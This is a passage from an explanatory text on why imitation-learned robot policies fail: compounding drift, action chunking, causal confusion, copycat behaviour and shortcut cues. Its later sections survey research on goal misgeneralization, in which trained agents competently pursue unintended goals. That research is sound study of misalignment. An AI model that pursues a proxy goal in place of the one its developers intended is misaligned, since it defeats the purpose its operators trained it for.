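A response of k = −1.5 would remove the deviation in the first system but more than double it in the second. With the best compromise, k = −0.3125, the deviation still grows by about 19 percent per step in both. The demonstrator knows which system it is controlling and responds correctly, but that response does not appear in its data.

Doing nothing would be safe in either system, but it would not imitate the demonstrator. In a simulation of the construction, random commands led to less error than any of the learned policies. During training, ordinary behavior cloning's error on held-out demonstrations fell while its execution error rose, so an engineer who tracked only the held-out error would have kept training.

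The theorem applies to policies that respond smoothly, use only the current state, and add no randomness that depends on the state. More complicated policies can avoid its result. But if uncorrected disturbances grow, the construction can force growth of 2ᴴ on any method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations. These designed worst cases don't establish how often a real arm behaves this way, but they do rule out a general guarantee based on low training loss.

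Demonstrations that spread out in every direction remove the problem, because they show the missing corrections. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting them by adding random disturbances to the expert's commands during execution, while recording the undisturbed commands. The disturbances push the system off course, much as Pomerleau's program made the van appear to have strayed, and the expert has to correct the deviations. A mixture of disturbed and undisturbed runs worked best, because disturbed runs alone give too little information about the intended path.

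### Short stretches of playback

Letting the policy observe less often can also reduce drift. While a robot executes an action chunk, its commands don't depend on its latest error, just as in playback. Zhang and colleagues prove that long enough chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if a deviation dies out while the robot continues with the same commands.

The reason is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a deviation shrinks to 0.9 of its size at each step under fixed commands, but each new prediction reacts badly and triples it. Over a chunk of ℓ steps, the deviation changes by a factor of

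3 × 0.9ℓ, with ℓ as the exponent of 0.9

A policy that predicts at every step multiplies the deviation by 2.7 per step. If it predicts in chunks of 8 steps, each chunk multiplies the deviation by about 1.29, so the deviation still grows. With chunks of 16 steps, the factor is about 0.56 and the deviation shrinks. The chunk length needed for the deviation to shrink rises only with the logarithm of the policy's overreaction, so fairly short chunks can be enough.

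In robot arms, the stability can come from the low-level controllers that drive the motors toward commanded positions, a form of the feedback that playback robots have always used. Zhang and colleagues tested chunks on a simulated task in which an arm hangs up a tool. The policies received the exact state of the scene and learned from a deterministic expert, so hidden information and inconsistent human behavior could not explain any benefit. Executing several actions in a row improved success much more than only training the network to predict several. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without this stability, chunks made performance far worse.

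### Is it the chunk or the older observation?

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested whether robots need to execute actions in chunks. They compared chunking policies with delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but use an observation from several steps earlier. A delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary one, so delay should not help if chunking helps only by reducing the number of decisions.

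| Success rate (%) | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-90 (90 simulated tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Tool Hang (simulated) | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On LIBERO-90, the delayed policy did better than chunks. Lazzati and colleagues explain that the robot had drifted less when an older observation was recorded, so that observation looks more like the training data. For certain smooth systems, they prove that single-step errors can grow as 2ᴴ over H steps, but that chunks and delays of k steps both limit the growth factor to the order of (k + 1)^(H/k). With H = 50 and k = 10, these factors are about 10¹⁵ and 160,000, though neither number is a realistic forecast. The (k + 1)^(H/k) limit holds only if the policy predicts later actions accurately from the older observation.

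The timing of human demonstrations also matters. When people opened a drawer, they often paused for several steps after reaching the handle. The image hardly changes during the pause, so the current image alone doesn't show whether the policy should wait or pull. A policy that uses an older image can reproduce the pause. Across LIBERO-90, the demonstrator's action was easiest to predict from the observation ten steps earlier. This explains only part of the benefit of chunks, because they also helped on tasks where the current image predicted the action about as well as an earlier one.

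A fixed delay was clearly worse than chunks on Tool Hang, but choosing the delay at random at each step recovered most of the difference. Training on chunks teaches a network to predict each action from observations of many ages. Lazzati and colleagues argue that using all these predictions has the benefits of combining several models, an effect Zhang's theory doesn't include. The two accounts are compatible on drift, since a delayed policy, like a chunked one, can't react immediately to its latest error.

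### Measuring whether errors shrink

In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) measured something close to the *a* in the recursion. On twelve simulated manipulation tasks, Goyal added a small error to one action and compared the resulting motion with an undisturbed one. After the error, the robot continued with fixed commands in one version, while in the other the policy predicted again at every step. Goyal counted a deviation as growing or shrinking only if its fitted rate was statistically clear and amounted to at least a doubling or halving over the measured period.

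Under fixed commands over 24 steps, at most 5.5 percent of the states in any data set showed clear shrinking, between 3 and 31 percent showed clear growth, and the rest showed neither. In the recursion, the unclear range corresponds to values of a between about 0.97 and 1.03, which would give an error of roughly 0.3 to 1.1 millimeters after 50 steps. These errors are far below the worst cases in the theorems, but the states don't show the reliable shrinking that Zhang's guarantee assumes.

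How often deviations grow depends on how many steps are measured. In a task where the arm lifts a cube, 21 percent of the demonstrated states showed growing deviations over 24 steps, but 70 percent did over the first eight. Deviations typically grew quickly and then leveled off, as they might if a wrong relative command left a lasting offset. A short chunk may therefore end while the error is still growing.

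When the policy predicted again at every step, errors often stopped clearly growing but seldom clearly shrank. Almost no states had an error that grew under fixed commands and shrank when the policy could respond. Goyal's policies had learned to imitate the demonstrator near the path, and most had no special training in returning to it. The experiment followed one error at a time and did not measure success at the tasks, so it doesn't show which chunk length is best. The results equally weaken the idea that chunks work mainly because the arm absorbs errors on its own and the idea that observing more often is enough to correct them.

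### What chunks cost

As in the example of the nudged cup, a robot that executes whole chunks responds late to changes in the scene. If a chunk of ten actions lasts half a second, a change at a random moment comes, on average, a quarter of a second before the next prediction. A policy with a fixed delay of ten steps responds to every change half a second late.

Many developers compromise by executing only the first part of each chunk. A long chunk does little harm if a fixture holds the workpiece still, but it is a poor choice if a person may move the workpiece during the task. This problem may not show up in the demonstrations, because a long chunk can match them perfectly if nobody moved anything during recording.

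## When does a cloned policy respond to the wrong cue?

If the objects start in the same places in every demonstration, a cloned policy can match all the demonstrations while using the wrong object as its cue. The error can appear in the policy's first action, before it has drifted from the demonstrations.

### An object and its tray

Suppose an object always sits in the middle of a tray, and the tray stands in a different place in each demonstration. A very simple policy computes the gripper's target along one axis as

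target = w₁ · (object position) + w₂ · (tray position)

If both positions refer to centers, they are equal in every demonstration, and the demonstrator always moved the gripper to that position. The policy therefore has zero loss whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1, as with the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2).

The data don't determine the two weights, so the result depends on the training procedure. Gradient descent adjusts each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss. Because the two inputs are equal in the training data, both weights change by the same amount at each step. If they start at zero, they end at one half each, which is also the perfect fit with the smallest w₁² + w₂². If someone then moves the object 10 millimeters within the tray, the gripper moves only 5 millimeters and misses by 5 millimeters.

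Playback gives both cues a weight of zero, so it would miss by the full 10 millimeters. An engineer who attaches the coordinate frame to the object sets the weights to 1 and 0 by hand, so the gripper follows the object exactly. The cloned policy's error is smaller than playback's but harder to predict, because nobody chose the weights.

Even a change of units can alter the result. If the program supplies the object's position and the target in centimeters but the tray's position in millimeters, the tray's number is ten times as large as before. Gradient descent therefore changes its weight ten times as fast and ends at w₁ = 1/101 and w₂ = 10/101. Moving only the object by 10 millimeters then moves the gripper about 0.1 millimeter, although the inputs contain the same information as before.

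Measurement noise can have a similar effect. If the camera locates the tray exactly but the object with a small random error, only the weights (0, 1) give zero loss. More demonstrations of the same kind would only make training more likely to produce these weights. Varying where the object sits in the tray would correct this, as varying the distance between the cup and the jug did. But as long as a fixture keeps the object centered, the wrong weights do no harm, and no test on that production line would reveal them.

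### The brake light

In causal confusion, a policy misidentifies the causes of the expert's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two identical networks that learn to drive from images of the windshield and dashboard. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, but a mask hides the dashboard from one network. Both networks reach a low training loss, but only the one with the mask drives well. The other has learned to brake only when the light is on. When it drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian.

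The tray was in place before the demonstrator acted, but the brake light comes on because the demonstrator brakes. Delson's robot had the same problem with the force along the wall, which only the robot's own change of direction could produce.

In causal notation, p(brake | light on) is the probability of braking when the light happens to be on, which is close to 1 in the recordings. The expression p(brake | do(light on)) is the probability of braking if somebody switches the light on by hand. This is no higher than the driver's usual rate of braking, because the bulb doesn't affect the driver. Behavior cloning fits the first probability, but a policy needs the second to work under changed conditions.

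An extra input can make a policy worse. In ordinary supervised learning, a misleading correlation does little harm if it also holds in the test data. In driving, many inputs carry traces of the previous action, which helps predict the next one because drivers mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment ago. Relying on these traces lowers the loss on recorded driving, but they stop being useful once the policy's own actions produce them.

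De Haan and colleagues cite results that Wang and colleagues obtained in a realistic video game. Adding the car's past positions to the input lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 0.99 to 0.83 on held-out demonstrations. But the policy with this history drove worse, averaging 6.5 collisions and 2.9 interventions, compared with 3.4 and 1.3 for the policy without it. The results varied widely between runs.

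### Adding a misleading cue on purpose

De Haan and colleagues ran a controlled test of this idea by adding the previous action to the policy's input in five simulated tasks. The tasks were MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley; Hopper, a one-legged robot; and three Atari games, where the previous action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. The comparison policies had the same networks and demonstrations but no usable record of the previous action.

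Policies trained without the added cue approached the demonstrator's performance as the number of demonstrations grew. Those trained with it either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or never did. In Pong, the policy trained with the cue had a lower loss on held-out demonstrations than the one trained without it, but a lower score in the game.

Statistics from the recordings could not distinguish the wrong cue from the real causes. In MountainCar, the two real causes of the demonstrator's actions carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about them, and the added cue carried 0.65. Under a standard test of causation, an input must still add information when the previous situation and action are known. All three values then fell below 0.03 bits, so the test would have rejected the real causes too. Those causes, the car's position and speed, follow exactly from the previous situation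 and action, so they add no further information.

De Haan and colleagues used experiments to choose among possible causes of the action. Each of the n inputs either causes the action or doesn't, so there are 2ⁿ candidate causal graphs. During training, they repeatedly picked a random subset of the inputs, blanked out the rest, and gave the network an extra input showing which ones were kept. One network thus learned a policy for every candidate graph.

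A cloned policy could use the object alone, the tray alone, both, or neither. The first three kinds of policy fit the demonstrations perfectly. Running all four with the object off center would tell them apart, because only the policy that uses the object alone would succeed every time.

Hopper has 14 inputs and so 16,384 candidate subsets of inputs, too many to try one by one. The program instead tries a sample, estimates how much each input raises or lowers the reward, and samples more often from the promising subsets. In a second version, an expert labels the situations where the candidate policies disagree most.

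After tens of trial runs, the program selected the correct inputs and recovered most of the lost performance on MountainCar and Hopper. DAgger, in which the expert labels situations from the policy's own runs, needed hundreds of labels to do about as well on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. For the Atari games, another network first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers. On two of the three games, the method matched a policy trained on compressed images without the added cue.

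The method works best if each input describes a single feature of the scene. Mixing MountainCar's inputs together with a fixed rotation lowered the reward from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert labels. The pixels of a camera image mix features much more thoroughly. The method also needs a reward or an expert on call, and a large part of behavior cloning's appeal is that it needs neither.

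Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, propose a check that needs neither. The experimenter randomizes the starting state before each demonstration. The software then keeps an input only if some feature of the starting state is statistically related both to that input and to the expert's actions soon afterward. If the object and tray were placed independently, the tray's starting position would affect the tray input but not the demonstrator's movement, so the software would remove that input. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions the procedure never removes an input that influences the expert's actions, though it may keep some irrelevant ones. One assumption is that the expert follows the same rule throughout the task.

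### Cars that stay stopped

A misleading cue can also be an input that the policy needs. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained policies in a driving simulator on a camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left". The speed is needed to determine whether to accelerate or brake. But a car that has stopped at a red light stays stopped for many recorded steps and starts moving in only one, so a speed of zero strongly predicts no throttle. The trained policies sometimes stopped and never started again, which Codevilla and colleagues call the inertia problem.

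The researchers counted the runs that failed because the car stood still with no throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures grew with the amount of training data. The figures for all timeouts, which include other slow driving, suggest how large the effect could be. In an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather and no traffic, timeouts rose from 4 percent of runs after 10 hours of demonstrations to 42 percent after 100 hours, and the success rate fell from 91 to 55 percent.

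The policy with more data also crossed more traffic lights on red (78 percent instead of 64), so the extra stopping is not explained by it stopping at more red lights. The increase did not occur in the same town with familiar weather, where timeouts fell from 13 to 8 percent.

Codevilla and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the network to predict the car's speed from the image. This makes its visual layers more likely to represent free road, curves and traffic lights, so the policy depends less on the speed input. In the empty, unfamiliar town with new weather, success rose from 66 to 90 percent, but some cars still failed to restart.

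Chance also affects which cue a policy uses. Two policies trained on the same demonstrations, differing only in their random seed, failed in different ways in dense traffic. One hit other vehicles more often, while the other ran out of time more often because it tended to stop even when there was no danger.

### Copying the previous action

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) studies policies that can infer the previous action from the last few observations. Suppose a recording of a car at a traffic light has 100 steps and one switch from brake to throttle. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action gets only the switch wrong, but on the road it would never drive off. Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem.

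Researchers tested whether cloned policies copy past actions in six simulated robots whose policies saw joint positions from two successive moments. For each robot, they trained a separate network to predict every action from the previous nine. The cloned policies' actions were easier to predict than the demonstrators' for all six, and on Hopper the prediction error was one-eighth as large. A simulated walker fell because its right knee kept repeating the same action, and some running robots never started to move. Predictable actions alone are weak evidence of copying, however, because a robot that has fallen or is standing still for another reason may also repeat its actions.

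The results of their remedy are stronger evidence. They trained a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal summary of its observations, and penalized the policy whenever this network succeeded. The second network also received the correct next action, so the policy only had to discard information about the previous action that the next action didn't already reveal.

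On Hopper, this made the policy's predictions on held-out demonstrations more than ten times worse, but its reward rose from 293 to 683. A further limit on the information in the summary raised the reward to 1,086, compared with the demonstrator's 1,780.

Removing the observation history would have been a poor fix, because a single observation showed the joints' positions but not their speeds. The ordinary policy did better with two observations than with one in five of the six tasks. On the running robot HalfCheetah, the second observation raised the reward from −38 to 820.

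The remedy also requires someone to know in advance that the previous action is the problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports causal confusion in a module trained on operators' corrections, and notes that each known case has needed either its own fix or expensive labeling by an expert. Nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another.

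### Is it drift under another name?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that many of these failures are a form of drift. In their example, a self-driving car brakes by mistake. Its policy takes the previous action as an input, and in the recordings that action predicts the next one well, so the car brakes again. The input was useful in training and became harmful only because the policy's own output fed back into it.

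Spencer and colleagues also object to the causal vocabulary. In the strict sense, an observation and an action are confounded only if p(action | do(observation)) differs from p(action | observation). They found no true confounders in de Haan's experiments, because the policy could observe every relevant variable. With unlimited data covering every combination of inputs, and a network able to represent the demonstrator's rule, behavior cloning would learn that rule. They therefore attribute the errors to too little data or an unsuitable network, and argue that feedback makes them worse.

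In their own tests, adding the previous action made little difference on most standard control tasks. HalfCheetah's reward, for example, fell from 4,388 to 4,338. The largest drop was on a simulated walker, from 5,349 to 4,451, but the results there varied widely. They also report getting reasonable results when they repeated de Haan's experiments with better optimization and different networks.

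Pfrommer and colleagues accept that behavior cloning would fail even with unlimited data if the demonstrator responded to something the policy could not observe. They give the example of a driver who hears a horn that the car's sensors don't record.

This argument depends largely on the data covering every combination of inputs. Recordings of a car with a brake light nearly do, because they include moments when the driver starts to brake with the light still off or releases the pedal with the light still on. These moments are rare, but a policy that copies the light gets them wrong, so a good network with enough data could learn not to copy it. The object and the tray always appear together in their recordings, so no amount of such data would show which one the policy should respond to.

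An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by taking a situation from the demonstrator's own run, changing only the suspected cue, and recording the policy's next action, since feedback can't affect a single action. If switching on the brake light by hand makes the policy brake on an empty road, the policy depends on the light. If its action stays correct but it still fails when it drives, drift is the better explanation. When the suspected cue is the previous action, both explanations may hold, because feedback can turn a small dependence into a long series of errors. The result is clearer for a cue that the robot's actions can't affect.

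### Unlimited demonstrations

Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, tested whether more data would solve the problem. They wrote programs that demonstrate simulated tasks with smooth, varied and occasionally mistaken movements, much as people do. The simulator can generate up to 200,000 steps a second, so a policy can train on a constant stream of new demonstrations instead of a fixed data set that it could memorize.

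Policies that received a history of observations had a lower loss and predicted the demonstrated actions more accurately, but could do worse at the task. Overfitting can't explain this. Park and Levine suggest that the policies may have copied the previous action, or that a longer input is more likely to contain something unfamiliar, but they don't settle on a cause. The result weakens the idea that a shortage of data is to blame, but it doesn't refute Spencer and colleagues, because even unlimited demonstrations miss many combinations of inputs if the demonstrator keeps to a narrow range of movements.

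In another experiment, Park and Levine multiplied the position coordinates in the input by 0.1 or by 10. The inputs contained the same information, and the training and validation errors were almost the same, but the success rates differed substantially. This can happen because scale affects which of several equally good fits training finds, as in the example of the tray measured in millimeters. On one task, they also measured how much each policy's actions differed from a fresh plan by the scripted demonstrator in the situations the policy itself had reached. This error tracked success better than the validation error did.

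### Camera angles that give away the task

The training data for general-purpose robot policies often combine collections from many laboratories, each with its own cameras, rooms and tasks. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, one such data set with more than a million recordings. In simulation, they told three of these policies to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can instead, a task from a different collection in the training data.

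Xing and colleagues then reproduced the problem with a real arm and π0, a vision-language-action model pretrained on large robot data sets. They trained it further on one task filmed from camera position A and another filmed from position B. When they gave it the instruction for the second task but filmed from position A, it tended to carry out the first task. Only 20 percent of its attempts with swapped cameras succeeded.

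The experimenter had set the camera's position and the arm's actions couldn't change it, so feedback can't explain why the policy chose the wrong task. The swapped pairing is still a distribution shift, but the experimenter caused it.

Their theory explains how a collection of data sets can create such a cue. They measure the link between task and viewpoint on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each determines the other). For two equally large collections that share no tasks and no viewpoints, the link is

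4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety of tasks and of viewpoints within each collection, measured as entropy in bits. With one task and one viewpoint per collection, C is 0 and the link is 1. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each, every one of the four entropies is 2 bits, so C is 8 and the link falls to one third. The viewpoint would still reveal which collection a scene belonged to and so rule out half of the tasks. Removing this clue requires viewpoints or tasks that the collections have in common.

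Xing and colleagues added demonstrations on the real arm with a third object, filmed from both camera positions. Success with the swapped cameras rose from 20 to 75 percent, and the policy stopped choosing the task by the viewpoint, although the new demonstrations did not show either of the original tasks from the other camera. Generating images from the missing viewpoints with software raised success to 55 percent.

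Xing and colleagues also suggest that networks may learn first from the inputs that differ most. This would explain why the policies followed the camera rather than the instruction, since the collections look very different from one another but have similar instructions. In the paper's supporting analysis of linear models, large differences have an effect like that of the tray's larger numbers.

Varied demonstrations help only if the factors vary independently. In simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own. A small vision-language-action model's success rate on new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero, because each viewpoint identified exactly one task.

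## When does a capable policy pursue the wrong goal?

A policy that depends on the wrong cue may still act skillfully, like the policies that went for a Coke can when Xing and colleagues asked for a spoon on a towel. In goal misgeneralization, a policy keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal, even though the training feedback was correct.

The best-known experiments use reinforcement learning, in which an agent (a policy acting in some environment) tries out actions, and training makes those that earn a numerical reward more likely. Cloned policies learn by copying a demonstrator, so the results don't automatically carry over to them.

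### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on the video game CoinRun. The character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin always lay at the right end, next to a wall. The levels varied too much for memorizing a few routes to work. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still got past the enemies and ran to the right end, generally ignoring the coin.

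An agent that pursues the wrong goal can still collect many coins, because the coin often lies in its path. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.1 percent of the test levels, compared with 55.5 percent for a baseline agent. The difference could be because the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels. Other tasks needed more variety. In a maze where an agent had to find cheese, they placed the cheese anywhere within a region in the upper right corner and enlarged the region from one experiment to the next. The agent still learned to head for the corner instead of the cheese unless the region was quite large.

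A policy can also pursue a useful step toward the right goal as if it were the goal itself. In another maze, agents earned a reward for opening chests, each of which used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

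Sometimes the feedback doesn't determine the goal. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of the trials. Every reward in training had been correct, but the rewards would have been the same whether the goal was defined by color or by shape. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the general point that if the training situations fit two substantially different goals, training may produce an agent that pursues the unintended one in other situations.

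### Following the wrong leader

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) describes an agent that had to visit colored spheres in a particular order in a simulated landscape. During training, an expert bot visited them in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot too and kept losing points, although its observations included the reward. It could still cross the terrain and reach spheres, so it had the skills to try another order.

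This agent imitated a demonstrator, but the researchers didn't train it by imitation. Its reward depended on the order in which it visited the spheres, not on how closely it resembled the expert. It learned to follow the expert because doing so earned the most reward.

For contrast, the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down. The agent again earned little reward, but this time because it could no longer navigate and got stuck.

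### How much skill has to survive?

Langosco and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization if the policy earns a low reward in the new environment and its path looks goal-directed. To make the second condition exact, they compare two explanations of the path τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The first number is the average probability of the path over possible reward functions R, assuming the policy pursues each one. The second is the average probability of the path over fixed policies d that optimize nothing. The weights η represent how plausible each candidate is beforehand. A path counts as goal-directed if the first number is larger.

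They tried this in a grid small enough to calculate both sums. A policy that went to the goal's old position after the goal had moved had a 99.99 percent probability of being goal-directed. The probability was 6.7 percent for a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The sums quickly become impossible to calculate in larger environments, and the results depend on the chosen weights.

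Another weakness, noted in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), is that Langosco and colleagues don't formally define a low reward. In CoinRun, an agent that ignores the coin still collects it in more than half the levels, so whether its reward counts as low depends on the definition.

Shah and colleagues use a broader definition that covers any learned system and doesn't require it to represent a goal internally. The behavior must be consistent with an unintended goal, and the system must be capable of achieving the intended one, if necessary after a little extra tuning. The second condition excludes a robot that takes the wrong cup because its camera image is too blurred to tell the cups apart.

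### Cases in policies trained by imitation

One of Shah's examples doesn't involve reinforcement learning. The language model Gopher was trained to predict human-written text, which is behavior cloning with words as the actions. The researchers showed it sample dialogues about arithmetic expressions with two unknown variables, in which the computer asked for both values before calculating. Given an expression with no unknowns, Gopher still asked questions such as "What's 6?" It may have adopted the goal of asking before answering, or it may just have copied the form of the samples.

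Robots provide better evidence. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language-action models that had learned one task in each simulated scene by asking for a different task in the same scene. The model π0.5 completed the requested task in 13.2 percent of the runs and the original task in 60.9 percent. It could clearly still complete a task, but it might have lacked the skill for the one requested.

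To find out, the researchers removed the original task's object from one group of scenes and repeated the requests. Success at the requested tasks rose from 24.4 to 54.4 percent. So in many of its failures, π0.5 was able to do the requested task but the familiar object diverted it, which comes close to Shah's definition.

A test on a real arm used three identical white cups in a row. The training data for this scene had 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle cup and one each for the left and right cups. When asked for the left or right cup, the robot went for the middle one in 15 of 20 trials and picked it up every time. The cups' positions changed between trials, so the robot had to locate the middle cup each time and couldn't have relied on a memorized motion. But it may never have learned what "left" and "right" meant, in which case it lacked a skill as well as the right goal.

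Clear cases are hard to find. In a discussion under *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post about Shah's paper, a member of the team recalls many attempts that were left out of the paper. The team had suspected, for example, that a language model used to summarize news would treat real-world facts as important and invent some when summarizing essays that had none. It sometimes did, but the overall impression was that "it does weird stuff".

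### Which factory failures qualify?

A playback robot that closes its gripper over an empty fixture doesn't meet either definition. It never had the ability to find parts, so that ability couldn't have survived the change. Without a sensor, no amount of tuning how the robot follows its stored joint angles would enable it to find a part, even if following them counts as pursuing a goal.

The same reasoning applies to the robots that reportedly painted each other at Hamtramck. Whether they were replaying the right program or the wrong one, they didn't adapt to anything in front of them.

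A seam tracker that follows a scratch comes closer to capably pursuing the wrong goal. It adjusts the torch to every bend in the scratch and would have followed the real seam just as well. But engineers wrote the rule it follows, and the tracker succeeds by that rule. Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization, where an agent scores badly on the measure used in training, from a badly specified reward, where the system scores well on the measure its designers gave it. The tracker is a case of bad specification, as is a robot whose engineer attached a motion to the wrong coordinate frame.

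The neural networks that mark seams in camera images are the nearest industrial match, because people trained them on correctly marked seams. When such a network marks a reflection, the robot competently follows the reflection. Whether this counts as pursuing the wrong goal depends on why the network marked the reflection. If it can't distinguish reflections from seams, it has lost a capability. Further training did repair most of these errors, which might satisfy Shah's allowance for extra tuning. But it is more natural to call them failures of vision, because otherwise almost any perceptual mistake that is easy to fix would count as a wrong goal.

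### Moving the object and its usual place

A cloned policy that is repeating a motion can look identical to one that is heading for a place. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that a policy still grasped at the air where the target object had been after researchers removed it, much like a playback robot over an empty fixture. A single run of this kind doesn't show which of the two the policy was doing.

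A better test uses the object that always sat in the middle of a tray. The tester first moves the tray and object together to new places to confirm that the policy can still do the job. Then the tester separates them and puts both in new places, using several arrangements. If the gripper takes a different route to the empty tray each time, the policy is pursuing the tray. A policy that only repeated a motion would reach neither the tray nor the object. One that gave the two cues equal weight would stop halfway between them, so it wouldn't be competently pursuing either. Finally, the tester takes the tray away. If the policy now picks up the object, it was already capable of achieving the intended goal.

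A fixed spot on the table can't be moved like a tray, so the tester has to change the arm's starting position. Suppose that in the demonstrations the arm always started at 0 millimeters and the object always stood at 300. The tester moves the object to 400 and starts the arm at 50. If the commands are relative movements, a repeated motion ends at 350, a policy heading for the old place ends at 300, and one heading for the object ends at 400. If the commands are target positions, the repeated motion also ends at 300, so the tester needs an obstacle in the usual path to distinguish it from a policy heading for the old place. But a collision would prove little if the demonstrations never included obstacles.

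In a related test, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped objects and recorded where the gripper first closed (*Seeing Is Not Reaching*). For five of six models, this was almost always where the requested object had been before the swap.

### Does the word "goal" add anything?

A skeptic could describe all of this without mentioning goals. In CoinRun, reaching the right end of the level coincided with getting the reward, and the agent learned to move right. Saying that the agent has a goal may suggest an intention that nobody has found in the network.

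It can also be hard to say which goal an agent has. Langosco and colleagues' agents might have been moving right or heading for the wall at the end, since both fit the training levels. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, which favors moving right. But the critic, a part of the training system that estimates future reward, gave its highest value to the spot just before the wall, which fits heading for the wall, even though it was trained on the same rewards as the agent.

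The usual reply is that a goal is a short description that predicts behavior in many situations. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, put this to the test with 108 agents that had learned to reach particular objects in mazes, such as a red cross. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs that can be made from 24 objects. Nothing in training required the choices to be consistent. For each agent, they gave every object a score and predicted that the agent would prefer A to B with probability

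1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Brown and Young left some pairs out when fitting the scores, and the scores predicted the more frequent choice for 89.7 percent of those pairs. If the agents had chosen erratically, the figure would have been about 50 percent.

The skeptic can accept this result, because an agent that responds to visual resemblance would also choose consistently. Shape affected these agents' choices more than color, whereas color mattered more to Langosco's agent when it chose between the gem and the line. The scores can be used to predict which of several learned correlations an agent will follow when it can't follow them all, but they don't show that the network contains a goal.

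The distinction also affects which repair will help. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann make this argument in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), using an agent that plans ahead. A better model of how the world works will help if the agent's current one is poor, but if the agent is wrong about what is worth achieving, a better model only makes it more effective at the wrong thing. Likewise, more practice at grasping would help a robot that drops the left cup, but a robot that always goes for the middle cup would just pick that one up more reliably. The term "learned correlation" describes both robots, so it isn't enough to choose a repair.

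### Finding the situations that matter

If a policy is simple enough, a person can look for the problem by reading it. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) includes a decision-tree policy that learned to cross a grid where the lava and the goal were always in the same places. Its rules solved that layout but clearly didn't express the general goal. However, the tree may only have memorized a route, which would count as a lack of capability under Langosco's definition. It is also impossible to read a network with billions of parameters this way.

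A more general approach is to concentrate training on situations where the intended goal and its substitute lead to different behavior. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why ordinary training may neglect these situations. Suppose a mouse earns 1 for reaching cheese, and the cheese is away from its usual corner in one of every 200 mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner can still average 0.995, against 1 for a perfect mouse. If training only gets within 0.01 of the best average, it may well produce the mouse that always runs to the corner.

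Regret is the difference between the best possible reward in a maze and the reward the policy gets. The mouse's average regret is 0.005, but its regret is 1 in a maze where it misses the cheese. Minimax-regret training therefore adds an adversary that picks the mazes with the highest regret, and the policy learns to keep even its highest regret small. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible will get within ε of the best reward under any new mixture of the same mazes, so it can't lose more than ε of reward by pursuing a substitute goal.

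In practice, the adversary has to find these mazes first. With ordinary training, the mouse kept running to the corner until about 10 percent of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere, compared with the roughly 2 percent that had largely fixed CoinRun. With regret-based training, 1 percent was enough. One method worked even when no such mazes existed at the start, provided its random edits to existing mazes could create them.

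Regret is also hard to estimate. When the best possible reward is unknown, the software can use the policy's best result so far in its place. If the policy has never opened a chest in some maze, its best result there is zero, and so is its estimated regret. The adversary then skips the maze the policy would learn most from. On the task with keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training for this kind of reason.

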